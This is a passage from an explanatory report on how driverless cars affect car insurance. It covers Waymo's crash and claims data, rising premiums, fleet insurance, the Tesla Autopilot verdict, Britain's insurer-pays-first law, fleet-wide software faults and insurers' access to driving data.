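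Few interviewees had an opinion about self-insurance by manufacturers, so we can conclude little from the five favorable answers. One start-up planned to insure its own fleet because it was confident in its technology. Skeptics thought carmakers would need an experienced insurer's help.

Experts gave an opinion on fleet insurance in 14 interviews, and all 14 were favorable. They thought autonomous vehicles would at first be too expensive for most people to buy and maintain, so companies would own them. Insurers already cover fleets of taxis and limousines and have an established way of paying their claims, so fleet insurance could work without a new law or a new kind of policy. But one manufacturer warned that it was too early to settle on "any concrete business model" for these fleets.

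## What has happened since driverless cars entered service

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its cars are Level 4 on the SAE scale, so nobody inside has to pay attention. They have now driven far enough to test the RAND guide's first forecast, that self-driving cars would crash less often than human drivers.

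### Crashes and liability claims

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported the company's estimate that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo put the reduction at 82 percent, which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on the crash rate it assumes for human drivers.

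The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes its independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles in Waymo's first four cities between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period.

Companies must report even minor damage to regulators, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They then read the remaining 736 reports, from several companies, and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 percent of the crashes to the police. Those included 64 crashes that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

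That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Chance could move a count of 64 up or down by about 16, so the true reduction is probably between 60 and 76 percent, assuming the researchers classified the reports correctly. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

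Insurers care more about claims than crashes, so Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers, first over 3.8 million miles and then over 25.3 million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims in the larger study. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when Waymo was compared only with people driving the newest cars, which have more safety aids. But the injury result is based on just two claims against Waymo, while the researchers would have expected about 26 against human drivers.

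| Analysis | Driverless miles | What it counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Injury crashes | 82% |

These studies cover many of the same miles, so they are not separate confirmations. Claims may have fallen further than crashes because Waymo's cars are seldom at fault. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. When a human driver rear-ends a Waymo car, that driver's insurer usually pays, and the crash doesn't become a liability claim against Waymo.

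The evidence for a large fall in claim frequency is good, but it comes from one company's taxis. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage. The results also do not apply to cars that people buy, which mostly have Level 2 systems that a driver must supervise. IIHS warns that watching a car drive itself is monotonous and that many people trust these systems too much.

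### Premiums

Car insurance has since become much more expensive. The guide put American spending on it at roughly $157 billion in 2009. Fortune (2025), reporting on a Goldman Sachs analysis, valued the industry at $432 billion, which may include commercial policies that the earlier figure left out. General prices rose by only about 50 percent over that period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for car insurance rose by about 20 percent in 2023 and 11 percent in 2024.

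Driverless cars can have had almost no effect on these totals. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a total of less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, so premiums would have been about the same whatever the cars' crash record.

The increase must therefore come from cars that people drive, through the cost of repairs, medical treatment and lawsuits. Repairs have the clearest connection with automation because sensors make minor damage more expensive to fix, as the technology executive with the $5,000 fender predicted. Medical prices and legal costs would have risen even without the sensors.

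Insurers doubt that even driverless cars will reduce costs as much as they reduce crashes. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* notes that total losses may not fall if repairs become more complex and the average claim rises.

If injury crashes fall by 81 percent, the average injury claim has to cost more than five times as much before total injury costs rise. Ordinary repair bills and hospital charges are unlikely to raise it that much, but very large jury awards might. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter warned that lower injury rates might not reduce robotaxi companies' liability losses in American courts.

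### Who insures the cars

Robotaxi companies have mostly turned to commercial insurance, as the experts interviewed for the 2020 RAND report expected. In September 2026 Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, for its planned European services. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes fleet, general liability and product liability insurance, with Allianz also handling claims and recovering vehicles. A victim should have less reason to care whether careless operation or defective software caused a crash, since the same insurer may cover both.

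According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 American states also have rules on liability coverage for autonomous vehicles, with minimums that range from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. These are far higher than the minimums for ordinary drivers, so a robotaxi's insurance is much less likely to run out before a victim is fully compensated. The extra coverage also raises operators' costs.

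Carmakers have moved more cautiously. Tesla has sold insurance to owners of its cars since 2019, but its customers are still legally the drivers, so this is personal car insurance, though it is unusual for a carmaker to sell it. Mercedes-Benz has said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, causes while driving. Level 3 cars remain very rare, so the promise has applied to few miles of driving.

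Lemonade, an American insurer, has gone furthest in charging less for miles driven by software. PYMNTS reports that the company charges Tesla owners about 50 percent less per mile when Full Self-Driving is on. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so the owner must watch the road. For example, an owner who pays 6 cents a mile for her own driving and covers 10,000 miles a year would pay $600 if she did all the driving and $450 if the software did half.

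The discount shows that one insurer is willing to risk money on the technology, but not that the technology halves claims. Drivers may switch the system on mainly where driving is easy, in which case those miles would have been cheaper to insure anyway. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body, is more cautious. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported NAMIC's view that insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they price automated miles differently.

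Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have a standard way to deal with a short record, called credibility weighting. They combine a customer's own claims with the average for similar customers and give the customer's record more weight as it grows:

expected claim rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Here Z, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the insurer gives to the company's own claims record. Suppose human drivers make four claims per million miles and a robotaxi company has made one. If the insurer sets Z at 0.75 in a city where the company has driven for years, it will expect 1.75 claims per million miles. In a new city with snow and narrow streets, the old record is less useful for predicting claims. With Z at 0.25, the insurer would expect 3.25 claims, nearly twice as many, although the car and its software are the same.

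The weighting also means that the lower premiums the guide forecasts will come later than the fall in crashes. The results from San Francisco and Austin suggest that insurers have reason to be careful about applying one city's record to another.

### A verdict against Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driving software concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

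In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Under ordinary negligence law, this would probably have been a simple case of a distracted driver. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had also sold a defective car. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they said it lacked three features: a limit on where Autopilot could work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

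The Chamber, a business federation, answers that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop for nonexistent hazards and cause a rear-end collision. The Chamber argues that the jury punished Tesla for fitting one safety technology without several more, and that other manufacturers may respond by leaving such technology out.

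This is close to the problem Anderson and colleagues raised with their example of automatic braking that prevents only some crashes, but it leaves out how Tesla described the product. Florida courts can judge a car by what ordinary consumers expect of it, so a company that encourages high expectations may have to meet them. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes McGee's confidence in Autopilot to Tesla's marketing. A manufacturer could keep its system and reduce this kind of liability by saying more plainly what the system cannot do.

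The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the main trade body for home, car and business insurers, signed the Chamber's brief. Car insurers could recover more of their payments if courts held manufacturers liable more often, but the association's members also sell most of Florida's commercial insurance, so some of them could end up paying for verdicts like this one. *Automated Vehicles* (2025), by the international law firm Clyde & Co, similarly says that product-liability claims in general bring in more defendants, and commercial policies with higher limits.

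Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had not ruled by October. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the victims' losses. The limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems failed in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

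Most of the money at stake is punitive damages. If the appeals court removed them all but upheld the finding that Tesla was one-third responsible, Tesla would still owe about $43 million for a crash in which the human driver was mostly to blame. That equals 2,150 insurance claims of $20,000 each. One verdict is not enough to predict how often juries will decide this way. This was the first from a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California state courts in 2023.

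### Britain's insurer-pays-first law

Britain has tried to spare crash victims this kind of lawsuit. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while lawfully driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people who are hurt, including the person who would otherwise have been the driver. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. According to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), the bill was meant to speed up compensation through the existing motor insurance system.

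If Lee's car had been driving itself in Britain when it hit Dana's, Lee's insurer would pay for Dana's injuries, and she would not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer would have to prove a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it could spread the cost of engineers and lawyers over many claims. Lee could claim for his own injuries too. The insurer may limit what it pays if an owner altered the software without permission or failed to install an update he knew was critical to safety.

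This differs from American no-fault insurance, in which Dana would claim from her own insurer. The British law also preserves her right to compensation for pain and suffering. Victims are paid quickly, which was the guide's main reason for considering no-fault, and the manufacturer can still end up bearing the cost.

The law applied to almost nothing in its first years because the government had not listed any cars as self-driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's duty to pay first and ties it to a new system for authorizing vehicles. Insurance Times reported that the government planned to start issuing permits for driverless taxis and buses in spring 2026, before the full system is in place. Waymo has been preparing to launch in London.

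The law firm Weightmans tells insurers in *Waymo's London entry and the Santa Monica child collision* that liability will move from drivers to software developers and manufacturers when a car drives itself. This is compatible with the 2018 Act if Weightmans means who finally bears the cost, since the victim still claims first against an insurer. Britain has had too few driverless crashes for anyone to know how often insurers will recover what they pay.

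### Faults that affect a whole fleet

In the guide, Anderson and his coauthors worried that a programming error could affect many cars at once. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several driverless cars had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, Fortune reported in November. Carscoops reported at the end of the month that the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

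Several cars made a similar mistake at the same place, as one would expect if they share software, but Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The cost was lost business, which ordinary liability insurance does not cover. Insurance Business's *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches* anticipated that a defective software release could stop many vehicles at once and lead to both a cluster of injury claims and lost income for the operator.

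The episode also supports the guide's suggestion that manufacturers could limit such losses by reaching their cars wirelessly. Waymo could take every car off the freeway without waiting for thousands of owners to visit a dealer, but only after someone had noticed the problem. A fault first discovered through a serious crash would be harder to contain.

The risk of a bad software update will matter more as fleets grow. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), the company wants five times as many cars by the end of 2027, which implies that it has about 4,000 now. If a bad update gave each car a 1 percent chance of crashing before engineers could stop the fleet, Waymo could expect 40 crashes today and 200 with the larger fleet. Insurers could use the extra miles to better estimate Waymo's normal crash rate, but they would learn little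 about the chance of such an update.

Insurers also have to consider conditions outside the car. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, gives vehicles that stop operating during fog or power cuts as an example of a new risk factor. It also warns that insurers may lack data on whether the cars are running the current software. A driver's age and accident record, which insurers have used for decades, don't help insurers assess either risk.

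### Access to driving data

Stanley and colleagues argued in 2020 that insurers would need manufacturers' data to price these risks and decide who should pay. Public data are still limited. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS needed that mileage to calculate Waymo's crash rate.

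The IIHS researchers also had to read and classify hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want regulators to collect mileage and crash data in a form that allows direct comparison with human drivers.

Insurers can get more information by contract. Lemonade's discount depends on knowing when Full Self-Driving is on, and an insurer that covers a fleet can ask for the operator's records before agreeing to a price. An insurer with no such contract is in a weaker position if a driverless car hits its customer, because the evidence of what the software detected and did may belong to the company it wants to claim from.

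In the Tesla case, the company told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an independent researcher then recovered them. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for violations she called willful and deliberate. The victims' families had lawyers, a federal court and a claim worth many millions of dollars, but an insurer trying to recover a $2,000 repair bill could not afford the same effort.
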